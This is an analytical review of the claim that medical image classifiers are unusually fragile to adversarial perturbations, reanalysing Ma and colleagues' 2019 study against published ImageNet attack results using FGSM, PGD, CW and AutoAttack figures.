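# Are medical imaging classifiers unusually fragile to adversarial perturbations?

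## What does it mean to say that a medical image classifier is fragile?

A medical image classifier is a program that takes a picture, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of the retina, and returns a diagnosis from a short fixed list. Nearly all current ones are neural networks trained on thousands of pictures already labeled with a diagnosis. Altering a picture very slightly, often by less than the eye can notice, can make such a network give a wrong answer with high confidence. Researchers call the alteration an adversarial perturbation and the altered picture an adversarial example. They first studied the problem on handwritten digits and everyday photographs, and by 2018 they had reproduced it on medical images.

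Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, made the stronger claim that smaller perturbations can fool networks that classify medical images than networks that classify photographs of animals, vehicles and household objects. Later authors often repeat this as settled. Judging the claim requires a measure of fragility, because practically every neural network trained in the usual way can be fooled by some perturbation, and the dispute is about how small that perturbation can be.

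### From pixels to a diagnosis

A digital image enters the network as a list of numbers. The networks in this literature usually take a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Many layers of arithmetic, governed by millions of adjustable weights, turn these into one score per class, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

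$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}$$

Here x is the image, z_k(x) is the score for class k, and the sum runs over all classes. The classifier's answer, h(x), is the class with the highest probability. With two classes, such as "collapsed lung" and "no finding", the probabilities depend only on the difference between the two scores. A difference of 0 gives each class a probability of 50%, and a difference of 2 gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 88%.

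During training, an algorithm measures the model's error on each labelled image with a quantity called the loss, ℓ. For classifiers, this is normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class. The algorithm computes the gradient, which is how the loss would change if each weight changed a little, and then shifts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels to find which direction to change each pixel to raise the loss.

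### How to put a number on fragility

The perturbation δ is the list of changes to all the pixel values. Its L∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single value, and the attacker must keep it within a perturbation budget ε, so ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. Researchers usually state ε in 255ths of the full brightness range, because an ordinary 8-bit image has 256 brightness levels. At ε = 1/255, the attacker can raise or lower each pixel value by up to one grey level.

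The same reported ε can allow perturbations of two different sizes, because some networks take pixel values between 0 and 1, where one grey level is 1/255, and others take values between −1 and 1, where it is 2/255. A change of less than half a grey level is lost to rounding when the image is saved as an 8-bit file. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) started from this limit of precision in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reasoning that a classifier should not respond to changes that the storage format would discard.

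Two measures follow. The robustness radius of an image is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer on it:

$$r(x) = \min \{\, \|\delta\|_\infty : h(x+\delta) \neq h(x) \,\}$$

Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly when an attacker may add any perturbation of size up to ε. A correctly classified image counts toward it if the image's radius, the size of the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, is larger than ε. A curve of robust accuracy against ε therefore shows how the radii are spread over the test set. In practice nobody computes the exact radius for a large network. An attack that succeeds at 2/255 proves that the radius is 2/255 or less, but a failed attack proves very little, since a better one might have worked, so weak attacks tend to overestimate robust accuracy.

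Many papers instead report an attack success rate, whose meaning depends on what counts as a success. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the percentage of inputs that the model misclassifies after perturbation, which includes images that the model already got wrong. Its very high rates come from networks that were pretrained on photographs and not retrained on medical images, so they are weak evidence about the fragility of working diagnostic models.

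### How an attacker finds the perturbation

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the simplest method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It moves every pixel value once, by the whole budget, in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x_{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(h(x), y))$$

where y is the true label and ∇ₓℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function discards the size of the gradient and keeps its direction, since under an L∞ budget there is no reason to move any pixel by less than it may move.

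A linear scorer, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, shows why this works so well. Suppose that it has 150,528 inputs on a scale from 0 to 1, that the average absolute weight is 0.001, and that a positive total means "diseased". The attacker raises each input that has a negative weight by ε and lowers each input that has a positive one. Every change now pushes the total the same way, and at ε = 1/255 the sum of the pushes is

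150,528 × 0.001 × 1/255 ≈ 0.59.

If the total works like the difference between two softmax scores, a change of at most one grey level per pixel is enough to lower an image's total from 0.3 (a 57% probability of disease) to about −0.29 (43%), which flips the diagnosis.

Random changes of the same size have almost no effect. If each input goes up or down by 1/255 with equal probability, most of the changes cancel, and the typical change in the total grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. For weights of equal size, it is about 388 × 0.001 × 1/255 ≈ 0.0015, nearly 400 times smaller than the worst case. Training on random noise also gives little protection against adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit network that misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Training it on images with random noise barely helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%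 for two kinds of noise, whereas training it on adversarial examples reduced the error to 17.9%. A model can therefore tolerate ordinary camera noise and still have a tiny robustness radius.

For the linear scorer, the radius is exactly the absolute value of the total divided by the sum of the absolute weights. An image with a total of 2 has a radius of 2/150.5, or about 3.4/255, while an image with a total of 0.3 has a radius of about 0.5/255. One model can therefore be more fragile than another because the margins between its classes are narrower or because its score changes more steeply with the pixels. Fragility also depends on input size. A 32 × 32 colour picture has only 3,072 inputs, so with the same average weight the worst-case change would be 0.012, although training would be unlikely to produce the same weights.

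Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough over short distances for the same arithmetic to apply. Where the loss surface bends, one big step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each:

$$x^{t} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x^{t-1} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(h(x^{t-1}), y))\big)$$

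The step size α is smaller than ε. If a pixel has moved more than ε from its original value, the projection Π_ε moves it back to the limit. Without the projection, twenty steps of ε/10 could move a pixel by 2ε. PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget. It is much stronger than FGSM on most models, so a study that uses only FGSM tends to overstate robust accuracy.

Both formulas describe an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance and changes the pixels to reduce the loss for that class. The two kinds of attack are the same when there are only two classes, because there is only one wrong answer. But a targeted attack is considerably harder than an untargeted one on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in a thousand classes that researchers use to train and test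 general-purpose networks. A fair comparison between a medical model and a photograph model has to account for this difference.

The attacker's access also matters. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's weights and compute its gradients. In a transfer attack, one kind of black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access and computes the perturbation on a substitute model, the surrogate, hoping it will also fool the target. These perturbations often work, but less reliably than white-box ones. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *LatAtk* that differences in architecture and training data between surrogate and target weaken the effect. White-box attacks give the tighter estimate of a robustness radius, and Ma and colleagues framed their claim in that setting.

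### The first attacks on diagnostic models

Medical image classifiers are usually made by fine-tuning a network that has already learned to classify ImageNet photographs. Developers replace its final layer, which has a thousand outputs, with one that has an output for each diagnosis, then continue training on medical images. The network is commonly ResNet-50, which has 50 layers and roughly 25 million weights. According to the literature review in *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning* (2024), most studies of attacks on medical images use networks designed for natural images.

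In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) followed this recipe for three tasks that had been used to showcase medical deep learning. The first was to identify referable cases (grade 2 or worse) of diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the eye's blood vessels, using the merged training and test images of a public competition. The second was to distinguish chest X-rays labeled "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) from those labeled "no finding" in the public ChestX-Ray14 collection, after dropping from the healthy group every patient who had received both labels at different times. The third was to separate benign from malignant moles in skin photographs. They held back 12% to 15% of the data for testing, and split the retinal and chest images by patient so that no one's images appeared in both the training and test sets.

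They then attacked each model with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.02, about 5/255 for pixel values between 0 and 1. For the transfer version, they computed the perturbations on a second, independently trained network of the same architecture. They also tried adversarial patches, which are conspicuous stickers optimised over the whole training set to work on any image and in any position. As a control, they pasted in patches cut from ordinary images of the class they wanted the model to predict.

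| Accuracy (%) | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 91.0 | 94.9 | 87.6 |
| PGD, white-box | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD, transferred | 0.01 | 15.1 | 37.9 |
| Ordinary image patch | 78.5 | 92.1 | 67.5 |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial patch, transferred | 3.9 | 9.7 | 1.4 |

Under the white-box PGD attack, the models were wrong on every image, with an average confidence of 100%. The transferred attack was nearly as effective against the retina model, but the skin model still classified more than a third of its images correctly, so how well attacks transferred varied across the three tasks. *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) brought the warning to the wider readership of *Science*.

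The 2018 experiments show that medical classifiers can be broken, but not whether they break at smaller perturbations than other classifiers do. The experiments included no photograph classifier, and accuracy was already zero at the only budget tested, so we can't tell how much smaller a budget would have sufficed. Finlayson and colleagues did write that medicine may be "uniquely susceptible", but for other reasons. Doctors disagree about borderline images, which makes tampering hard to spot. Hospitals standardise how they take pictures, so an attacker need not allow for changing light and angle. Billing by diagnosis gives people a motive for fraud. These reasons affect how likely and how profitable an attack is, not how large the perturbation must be.

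### The comparative claim

Ma and colleagues took over the data protocol, the three tasks and the ResNet-50, and asked the comparative question. In their list of findings they wrote that attacks on medical images succeed more easily than attacks on natural images, and glossed this as "less perturbation is required to craft a successful attack". Their yardstick was the smallest budget at which most attacks, for instance more than 99%, succeed. If ε₉₉ stands for that budget, the claim is

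ε₉₉(medical model) < ε₉₉(natural-image model),

and they put the two sides at under 1/255 for strong attacks and over 8/255. Showing that a medical model collapses at some small ε supports only the left-hand side. The inequality also needs a photograph model that faces an equally strong attack with the same goal, on the same pixel scale.

They are more careful in the abstract, where they write that medical networks "can be more vulnerable", than in the discussion of results, where they write that attacking medical images "is much easier". A few examples would be enough to establish the first claim, but the second reads as a general law. The phrase "medical images" is also imprecise, because a robustness radius depends on both the model and the image. A different network trained on the same X-rays may have quite different radii.

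Ma and colleagues suggested that the complex biological textures of some medical images contribute to fragility by creating more regions where small changes matter. They gave more weight to a second cause, that networks built for large photograph collections have far more adjustable weights than simple medical tasks require. They thought this overparameterization produces a sharp loss landscape, in which the model's error climbs steeply as the pixels change. A later explanation focuses on the data, particularly how similar two medical images with different labels can be.

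Other authors mostly dropped the hedges when they repeated the claim. *Adversarially Robust Medical Classification via Attentive Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wasserman, 2022) opens by saying that medical classifiers "have been shown to be especially susceptible", although one of its chest X-ray models kept about 80% accuracy at ε = 0.32, sixteen times the budget Finlayson and colleagues had used. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (Liu, August 2025) cites Ma and colleagues as having found medical images "significantly more vulnerable", and gives texture and overparameterization as the reasons. Liu's own experiments used patient questionnaires, not images. Li and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that Ma and colleagues had "demonstrated" that attacks on medical images need smaller perturbations, and then designed a new attack.

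Papers from 2026 still repeat the claim that medical image classifiers are unusually fragile. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, a paper on malaria microscopy, says medical images "might" be more susceptible than natural ones and cites another group for the idea that medical scans are "uniquely vulnerable". *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, states without reservation that medical systems show "substantially lower algorithmic stability" than models trained on natural images. As evidence, it reports that perturbations of ε = 0.004, about one grey level, cut accuracy to 25.6% on CT scans, 23.9% on mammograms and 6.4% on MRI, but it gives no comparable figures for photograph classifiers.

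## What did the study behind the claim measure?

Ma and colleagues trained five diagnostic networks, attacked each with four standard methods over a range of budgets, and recorded how far its accuracy fell. They report no such figures for a photograph classifier. For photographs, their comparison uses a single number, 8/255, from an earlier paper by other researchers.

### Five datasets and one network

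The three main tasks come from Finlayson and colleagues, and each sorts retinal, chest X-ray or skin images into two classes. To see whether the number of classes matters, Ma and colleagues also built a three-class X-ray set by adding images labelled "mass" (a large abnormal spot in the lung), and a four-class set by also adding images labelled "nodule" (a smaller spot).

| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Test images |
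|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 2 | 75,397 | 10,644 |
| Chest X-ray | 2 | 53,219 | 8,383 |
| Skin | 2 | 18,438 | 533 |
| Chest X-ray with masses | 3 | 54,769 | 9,980 |
| Chest X-ray with masses and nodules | 4 | 57,059 | 10,396 |

The skin test set is small, with under 3% of the skin images, whereas Finlayson's group had held back 15% for testing. A single image changes the accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points. Finlayson also warns of "big problems in these datasets" in *adversarial medicine*, the code repository for the 2018 experiments, without specifying the problems, and trusts the datasets only for proofs of concept.

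All five networks are ResNet-50 models that start from ImageNet weights. Ma and colleagues replaced the final layer with a layer of 128 units, followed by an output layer with one unit per class. They placed dropout between the two, which switches off a random fifth of the units at each training step to discourage memorising. They cropped every image to 224 by 224 pixels, rescaled the pixel values to run from −1 to 1, and trained for 300 passes through the data with random rotations, shifts and horizontal flips. They then froze the weights and attacked the networks, none of which had any defence.

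### The four attacks

The attacks are white-box and use an L∞ budget of ε. FGSM takes one step of size ε. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes 40 steps of ε/40 and recomputes the gradient after each one. PGD starts from a random point and takes 20 steps of ε/10, which leaves room to change direction within the budget.

The fourth attack bears the names of Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner and usually goes by CW. In the version used here it moves like PGD, with 20 steps of ε/10, but it follows a different quantity:

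$$\hat{f}(x) = \max\big(z_y(x) - z_t(x),\; -\kappa\big)$$

Here z_y is the score of the true class, z_t is the score of a rival class, and κ sets the rival's lead at which the quantity stops decreasing. The attacker lowers this quantity until the rival wins. Softmax probabilities flatten out near 0% and 100%, so the ordinary loss of a very confident model may have almost no gradient, but the difference between two scores still has one the attacker can follow.

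Ma and colleagues describe the attacker's goal inconsistently. In their general description of the methods, they say they focus on targeted attacks, and they give the targeted formulas. In the experimental settings, they say the attacks are untargeted, and they describe raising the loss on the correct class. The discrepancy doesn't matter for the two-class tasks, which have only one wrong answer, but it could matter for the three- and four-class X-ray models. For those models, the experimental settings are the better guide because they describe what the group ran.

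### Accuracy at one 255th

The budgets run from 0.2/255 to 5/255. At 1/255, the three iterative attacks had already broken all three two-class models:

| Accuracy (%) at ε = 1/255 | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.03 | 93.99 | 87.62 |
| FGSM | 1.15 | 1.90 | 29.98 |
| BIM | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| PGD | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| CW | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

The first row has a different denominator from the other four. The skin model classified 467 of its 533 test images correctly, which is 87.62%. The PGD figure of 0.43% is two images out of 467, whereas two out of 533 would be 0.38%. The attack rows therefore give the share of initially correct images that are still classified correctly after the attack, which is slightly higher than robust accuracy in the usual sense. The difference is largest for FGSM on skin, where the 140 images still classified correctly are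 30.0% of the initially correct images and 26.3% of the whole test set.

These results are strong evidence of fragility. Each flipped image has a robustness radius of at most 1/255 on the group's scale, and a better attack could only lower the models' measured robustness. FGSM alone flipped over 98% of the correctly classified retinal images and X-rays. The skin model was more robust to FGSM, which hints that fragility differs among medical tasks.

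Ma and colleagues used one architecture and reported no repeated training runs, so their tables don't show how much the figures would vary between runs. Finlayson's repository reports nearly identical results for Inception, a different family of image networks. This is weak evidence that the choice of architecture matters little, because the comparison used ε = 0.02, a budget large enough to drive accuracy to zero, where differences between networks would be hard to see.

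### More classes made the X-ray models easier to fool

At 1/255 the iterative attacks left nothing to compare on the X-ray models, so the useful figures come from a smaller budget, 0.3/255:

| Accuracy (%) at ε = 0.3/255 | Two classes | Three classes | Four classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.99 | 90.01 | 84.26 |
| FGSM | 16.26 | 10.07 | 3.01 |
| BIM | 1.60 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| PGD | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
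| CW | 0.49 | 1.84 | 0.17 |

Under PGD, roughly 44, 27 and 7 images out of many thousands were still classified correctly. The trend is fairly consistent, but CW was least successful on the three-class model, and FGSM at 1/255 left 2.14% of images correctly classified with three classes, compared with 1.90% with two.

Extra classes plausibly help an untargeted attacker, who with four classes has three wrong answers to choose from and needs only the nearest. They do not help a targeted attacker in this way, and the chosen class may be far away. Ma and colleagues do not distinguish between these cases. Their abstract lists the small number of classes as the first reason medical networks are easier to attack, yet they conclude from the X-ray experiment that datasets with multiple classes are "even more vulnerable". They add that this result agrees with work on natural images, where datasets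 with many classes are generally harder to defend than those with few.

If more classes make an untargeted attack easier, an ImageNet model with a thousand classes should, other things being equal, be easier to fool than a two-class X-ray model. Medical models could still be more fragile, but the number of classes would not explain why.

### How good was the chest X-ray model?

Ma and colleagues report that the two-class X-ray model has a clean accuracy of 93.99% but an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of only 61.25%. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher disease score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

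Accuracy and AUC can diverge when one class dominates. If 97 of every 100 X-rays show no finding, a program that always answers "no finding" has an accuracy of 97% and an AUC of 0.5. Finlayson and colleagues saw this effect when they pasted patches from ordinary images onto their chest X-rays. Accuracy stayed at 92.1%, while the AUC fell from 0.937 to 0.539, barely better than chance.

Ma's group does not state how many of the X-rays belonged to each class, but their numbers allow an estimate. The skin results show how they calculated AUC. When the calculation uses the model's final yes-or-no answers in place of its scores, many pairs of images tie. With s for the share of diseased images that the model labels correctly and t for the share of healthy ones, a pair comes out in the right order with probability st, and ties count as half:

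$$\mathrm{AUC} = st + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[s(1-t) + (1-s)t\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(s+t)$$

The resulting AUC is the average of the accuracies on the two classes. Every AUC reported for the skin model fits this calculation if the smaller class has 135 images and the larger has 398. The clean AUC of 78.74% follows if the model classified 82 images in the smaller class (60.7%) and 385 in the larger (96.7%) correctly. The 0.74% under PGD follows if it classified one image in each class correctly, and the 0.13% under BIM follows if it classified only one image correctly, from the larger class.

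On the skin images, FGSM affected the two classes very differently, which the overall accuracies don't show. Only 5 of the 82 correctly classified images in the smaller class, presumably the malignant lesions, were still classified correctly after the attack, compared with 135 of the 385 in the larger class. So, at least for this weak attack, it was much easier to fool the model into missing a cancer than into raising a false alarm.

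The X-ray model looks worse on the same reading. It classified 7,879 images correctly, and 150 of those were still classified correctly after FGSM. The reported AUC of 0.96% after the attack is possible only if all 150 came from one class, which must then account for nearly all of the model's correct answers. The clean figures imply that this class, presumably "no finding", makes up between about 95% and 99% of the test set. A program that gave that answer for every patient would therefore have been more accurate than the trained network, which scored 93.99%. The network also labelled only about a quarter of the collapsed lungs correctly.

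Ma's 61.25% and Finlayson's 0.937 aren't directly comparable, since the two groups seem to have computed different things. Ma's figure seems to be an average of two per-class accuracies. Finlayson's transferred attack left an accuracy of 15.1% with an AUC of 0.014, and at that accuracy an average of two per-class accuracies could not be as low as 0.014. Ma's network may have ranked X-rays better than 61.25% suggests, and a lower threshold for reporting a collapsed lung might have caught more cases.

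The X-ray model is still fragile despite the imbalance. It nearly always answers "no finding", yet PGD changed its answer on every image at 1/255. But the imbalance does change the clinical meaning of the result. On this estimate, at most about a hundred of the attacked images were correctly detected collapsed lungs, so the X-ray figures almost entirely describe attacks that made healthy patients look sick, and they are weak evidence about attacks that hide disease. The model is also a poor representative of a working diagnostic system, and some of its fragility may come from how badly it learned the task. The skin model does not have this problem, because always choosing the larger class would have given it 74.7% accuracy, well below the 87.62% it achieved.

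### Half a grey level or a whole one

The networks took pixel values between −1 and 1, but Ma and colleagues do not say whether they applied ε = 1/255 on that scale. If they did, they changed each pixel by at most half a grey level. If they converted ε to that scale first, the limit was a full grey level. Their formulas add the perturbation directly to the network's input, which makes the half-level limit more likely.

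The models are extremely fragile on either reading, and on the half-level reading they are twice as fragile as they appear from the number. The ambiguity matters more in comparisons with the figures for a photograph classifier.

At a budget of 0.3/255, the largest change to a pixel is 0.3 or 0.15 of a grey level. Saving the image as an 8-bit file would round this change away, so an attacker would have to feed unrounded numbers straight into the network. The results at this budget are therefore better read as a measure of how close the images lie to a decision boundary than as a forecast of what a fraudster could do with an edited file.

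### Where the figure for photographs comes from

After the two-class results, Ma and colleagues write that medical images are much easier to attack than images from ImageNet or CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. They say that images from those two datasets often need a perturbation above 8/255 before targeted attacks generally succeed. They cite one graph in a 2017 paper by Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio, *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. That paper attacks an Inception network trained on ImageNet, so it is not evidence about CIFAR-10.

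The medical and photograph sides of the comparison differ in several ways. The medical models were ResNet-50 networks with two to four classes, while the photograph model was an Inception network with a thousand classes. The medical attacks sought any wrong answer, but the 8/255 figure is for attacks that seek a specific one. Ma and colleagues judged their medical models by whether more than 99% of attacks succeeded, and they gave no comparable rate for the photographs. If the 8/255 is in ordinary grey levels and their ε is not, the scales differ too.

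Every attack on a two-class model is also a targeted one, such as trying to get a mole classified as "benign". But that attack aims at the only alternative, while a targeted attack on a 1,000-class model aims at one of 999, some of which look nothing like the original picture. That difference alone could explain a gap between 1/255 and 8/255, with no contribution from biological texture or oversized networks.

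Ma and colleagues also show saliency maps, internal representations and loss surfaces for a handful of natural images beside medical ones, to explain why medical models are more fragile. These examples cannot replace the missing accuracies on natural images, because a few chosen images are little evidence of how often an attack succeeds across a test set.

The second half of the paper, on detecting attacks, also relies on figures from earlier publications. The group trained simple programs to separate attacked medical images from clean ones by their internal features, and the best reached detection AUCs above 98% against all four attacks. They compared these with published AUCs for natural images, which were often below 80% for some attacks. None of the attacks was designed to evade the detectors, so the high scores may not hold against an attacker who knows a detector is there.

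The journal version, published in *Pattern Recognition* in February 2021, kept the comparative claim. In its highlights, Ma and colleagues write that medical image networks are easier to attack than non-medical ones, dropping the "can be" from the preprint's abstract, but they still word the proposed causes cautiously.

The most useful control would have been to attack the ImageNet classifier from which each medical network was fine-tuned, which had the same ResNet-50 architecture and input size. Running the same untargeted PGD on it, at the same budgets and pixel scale, would have taken little work and given a figure for photographs to compare with the 0.00%, 0.00% and 0.43%. A two-class photograph task, such as telling cats from dogs, would then have separated the effect of medical images from the effect of having few classes.

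## How small a perturbation fools an ordinary ImageNet classifier?

An undefended ImageNet classifier mislabels nearly every photograph at a perturbation budget of about 1/255 to 3/255, if the attacker accepts any wrong answer. The 8/255 that Ma and colleagues used for photographs comes from a harder task, in which the attacker had to push each picture towards the least plausible of a thousand classes.

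### The graph behind 8/255

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016; Ma and colleagues cite the 2017 version) attacked Inception v3 in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, using all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. Their graph plots accuracy against budgets of 2 to 128 grey levels (2/255 to 128/255) for three methods. FGSM and BIM are untargeted, meaning that any wrong class counts as a success. The iterative least-likely class method targets the class to which the network gives the lowest probability. BIM and the least-likely class method both change each pixel by one grey level per step, and take ten steps at 8/255.

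Kurakin's group added the targeted method because untargeted errors on ImageNet can be "uninteresting", such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. Making the classifier mistake a dog for an airplane is a better demonstration, but it requires a larger perturbation.

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, a companion paper by the same three researchers (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), reports that the least-likely class method cut the accuracy of an undefended Inception v3 from 78.3% to 23.3% at 2/255, 5.5% at 4/255, 1.8% at 8/255 and 0.7% at 16/255. Among images the model initially classified correctly, the attack therefore succeeded on about 97.7% at 8/255 and 99.1% at 16/255. It reaches Ma and colleagues' 99% threshold between those two sizes, so "above 8/255" is a fair reading of the targeted curve.

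The untargeted curve would have matched the medical attacks better, but it is not a usable baseline because BIM left 31.4% of images correctly classified at 2/255 and 25.9% even at 16/255. That plateau probably comes from how Kurakin's group ran the attack, since later attacks on the same architecture succeeded on every image. The graph also starts at 2/255, so it doesn't cover 1/255, where the medical models had already collapsed.

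### The same network at one grey level

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, attacked Inception v3 on 1,000 photographs that it classified correctly. Instead of fixing a budget, they searched for the smallest perturbation that worked on each photograph. They compared their own L∞ attack with an iterative gradient-sign method similar to BIM. Converted to grey levels, the average perturbations were:

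| Attacker's goal | Carlini and Wagner's attack | Iterative gradient sign |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong class | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| An average target class | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| The least likely class | 2.6 | 7.7 |

Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded every time, and the gradient-sign method succeeded at least 98% of the time. The bottom right value in the table is close to Ma and colleagues' 8/255, and the top row is close to their medical value. The network and photographs are the same throughout the table, so the choice of goal and attack alone can produce a nearly eightfold gap.

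The untargeted figure of 1.0 may be too high. Carlini and Wagner rounded their adversarial images to whole grey levels before counting successes, so no successful perturbation could be smaller than one level. Their reported average is 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, or at most 1.15 grey levels, allowing for rounding to three decimals. If that average refers to the rounded images, a perturbation of one level was enough for at least 85% of the photographs.

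They also write that they can give an ImageNet picture any label by flipping the lowest bit of each pixel, a change of one grey level. The average changes they report for chosen targets are above one level, so this cannot hold for every picture and target.

Ma and colleagues also applied the 8/255 figure to CIFAR-10, but Carlini and Wagner's results do not support it there either. Their attack on a small CIFAR-10 network with 80% accuracy needed an average of 2.3 grey levels to reach the easiest of the nine wrong classes and 4.8 to reach the hardest. Some images may have needed more than 8, but a typical image did not.

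### Why the target matters, and when it does not

A simplified picture behind DeepFool, an earlier untargeted attack, explains the effect. It treats the network as linear, with a flat boundary between every pair of classes. Let z_y be the score of the true class, z_k the score of another class k, and w_y and w_k the weights that produce the two scores. Under an L∞ budget, the smallest perturbation that lifts class k level with the true class has size

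$$r_k(x) = \frac{z_y(x) - z_k(x)}{\lVert w_y - w_k \rVert_1}$$

where the denominator is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of weights. This is the same calculation as for the linear scorer in the first section, with the gap between two scores in place of the single total. An untargeted attacker needs only the nearest boundary, whereas an attacker with target t must at least cross the boundary with t:

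$$r_{\text{untargeted}}(x) = \min_{k \neq y} r_k(x) \;\le\; r_t(x) \;\le\; r_{\text{targeted}}(x)$$

The last inequality holds because the target must overtake every other class as well as the true one.

Suppose a picture of a husky has 150,528 inputs and the weights of any two classes differ by 0.001 per input on average, so the denominator is about 150.5. If the score for "malamute" trails the score for "husky" by 0.5, the attacker needs a perturbation of 0.5/150.5, or about 0.85/255. If "airliner" trails by 5, reaching it takes about 8.5/255. The picture's robustness radius is 0.85/255, but a paper that tested only the airliner target would report a figure ten times larger.

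With two classes, there is only one r_k, so the targeted and untargeted radii are equal. An attacker has one boundary to cross in a two-class medical model and 999 to choose from in an ImageNet model. Adding a class cannot raise the minimum r_k if the existing scores stay the same, but training with an extra class changes all the weights, so in practice this is only a tendency. It fits the X-ray results of Ma and colleagues, whose models became easier to fool as the number of classes rose from two to four.

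The similarity of the classes matters as well as their number. Adding one more breed of sled dog might halve the husky's radius, while adding a hundred kinds of aircraft would hardly change it. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) suggest in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* that learning to separate dog breeds makes a network more accurate but may also make it easier to fool with small perturbations.

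Robustness also varies widely between the classes of a single model. In *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021) attacked a large image classifier with perturbations of size 0.3/255. It misclassified every picture of the class "screen" but no picture of "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid. ImageNet has a separate class for monitors, which may explain the failures on "screen".

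The gap between targeted and untargeted attacks also depends on the attack method. Su's group found that targeted FGSM succeeded less than 3% of the time on each of the 18 ImageNet networks they tested, and that a larger perturbation budget lowered the success rate further. A single large step toward a distant class usually ends outside that class. They found that taking ten small steps instead was enough for a high success rate.

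Networks trained on the same photographs also differ from each other. Su and colleagues fitted a formula to the most robust networks at each level of accuracy, using iterative attacks with random targets:

average L∞ perturbation ≈ (2.9 × ln(1 − accuracy) + 6.2) / 100

On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, it gives a perturbation of about 9.6/255 for AlexNet, a 2012 network with 56.9% accuracy, and about 2.8/255 for NASNet, which has 82.7%. So a figure above 8/255 fits an old, inaccurate network under a targeted attack, but not the more accurate networks that followed.

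### Untargeted attacks below one grey level

Benz's group ran an experiment close to the control that Ma and colleagues left out. They attacked a standard ImageNet ResNet-50 with untargeted 20-step PGD, using 224 by 224 pixel inputs and a pixel scale from 0 to 1. They also tested the vision transformer ViT-B/16, a newer kind of network that cuts a picture into patches and learns how the patches relate. Their test pictures came from a 2017 competition set. ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of 93.0% on that set, against 76.1% on the ordinary ImageNet validation set.

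PGD can miss perturbations that a stronger attack would find. *RobustBench* (2020), a public robustness benchmark, therefore uses AutoAttack. AutoAttack combines white-box and black-box attacks, and it has lowered almost all the robustness figures that researchers had published for their defences. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that, at a budget of 0.001 (about 0.26/255), ViT-B/16 kept 48.9% accuracy under PGD but 39.8% under AutoAttack.

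*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) reports AutoAttack results on the full validation set for ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a smaller vision transformer. The table lists these results alongside those of Ma and colleagues, converted from a share of initially correct images to a share of all test images. All attacks are white-box and untargeted, and all models are undefended.

| Robust accuracy (%) | Attack | Clean | ε = 0.1/255 | 0.26/255 | 0.3/255 | 0.5/255 | 1/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 | Source |
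|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, ResNet-50 | PGD | 93.0 | 64.2 | – | 13.7 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | – | Benz and colleagues |
| Photographs, ViT-B/16 | PGD | 90.7 | 77.4 | – | 36.4 | 13.5 | 2.5 | 0.1 | – | Benz and colleagues |
| Photographs, ResNet-50 | AutoAttack | 76.9 | – | 17.8 | – | – | – | – | 0.0 | *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* |
| Photographs, DeiT-S | AutoAttack | 76.8 | – | 22.1 | – | – | – | – | 0.0 | *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* |
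| Retina, ResNet-50 | PGD | 91.0 | – | – | – | – | 0.0 | – | – | Ma and colleagues |
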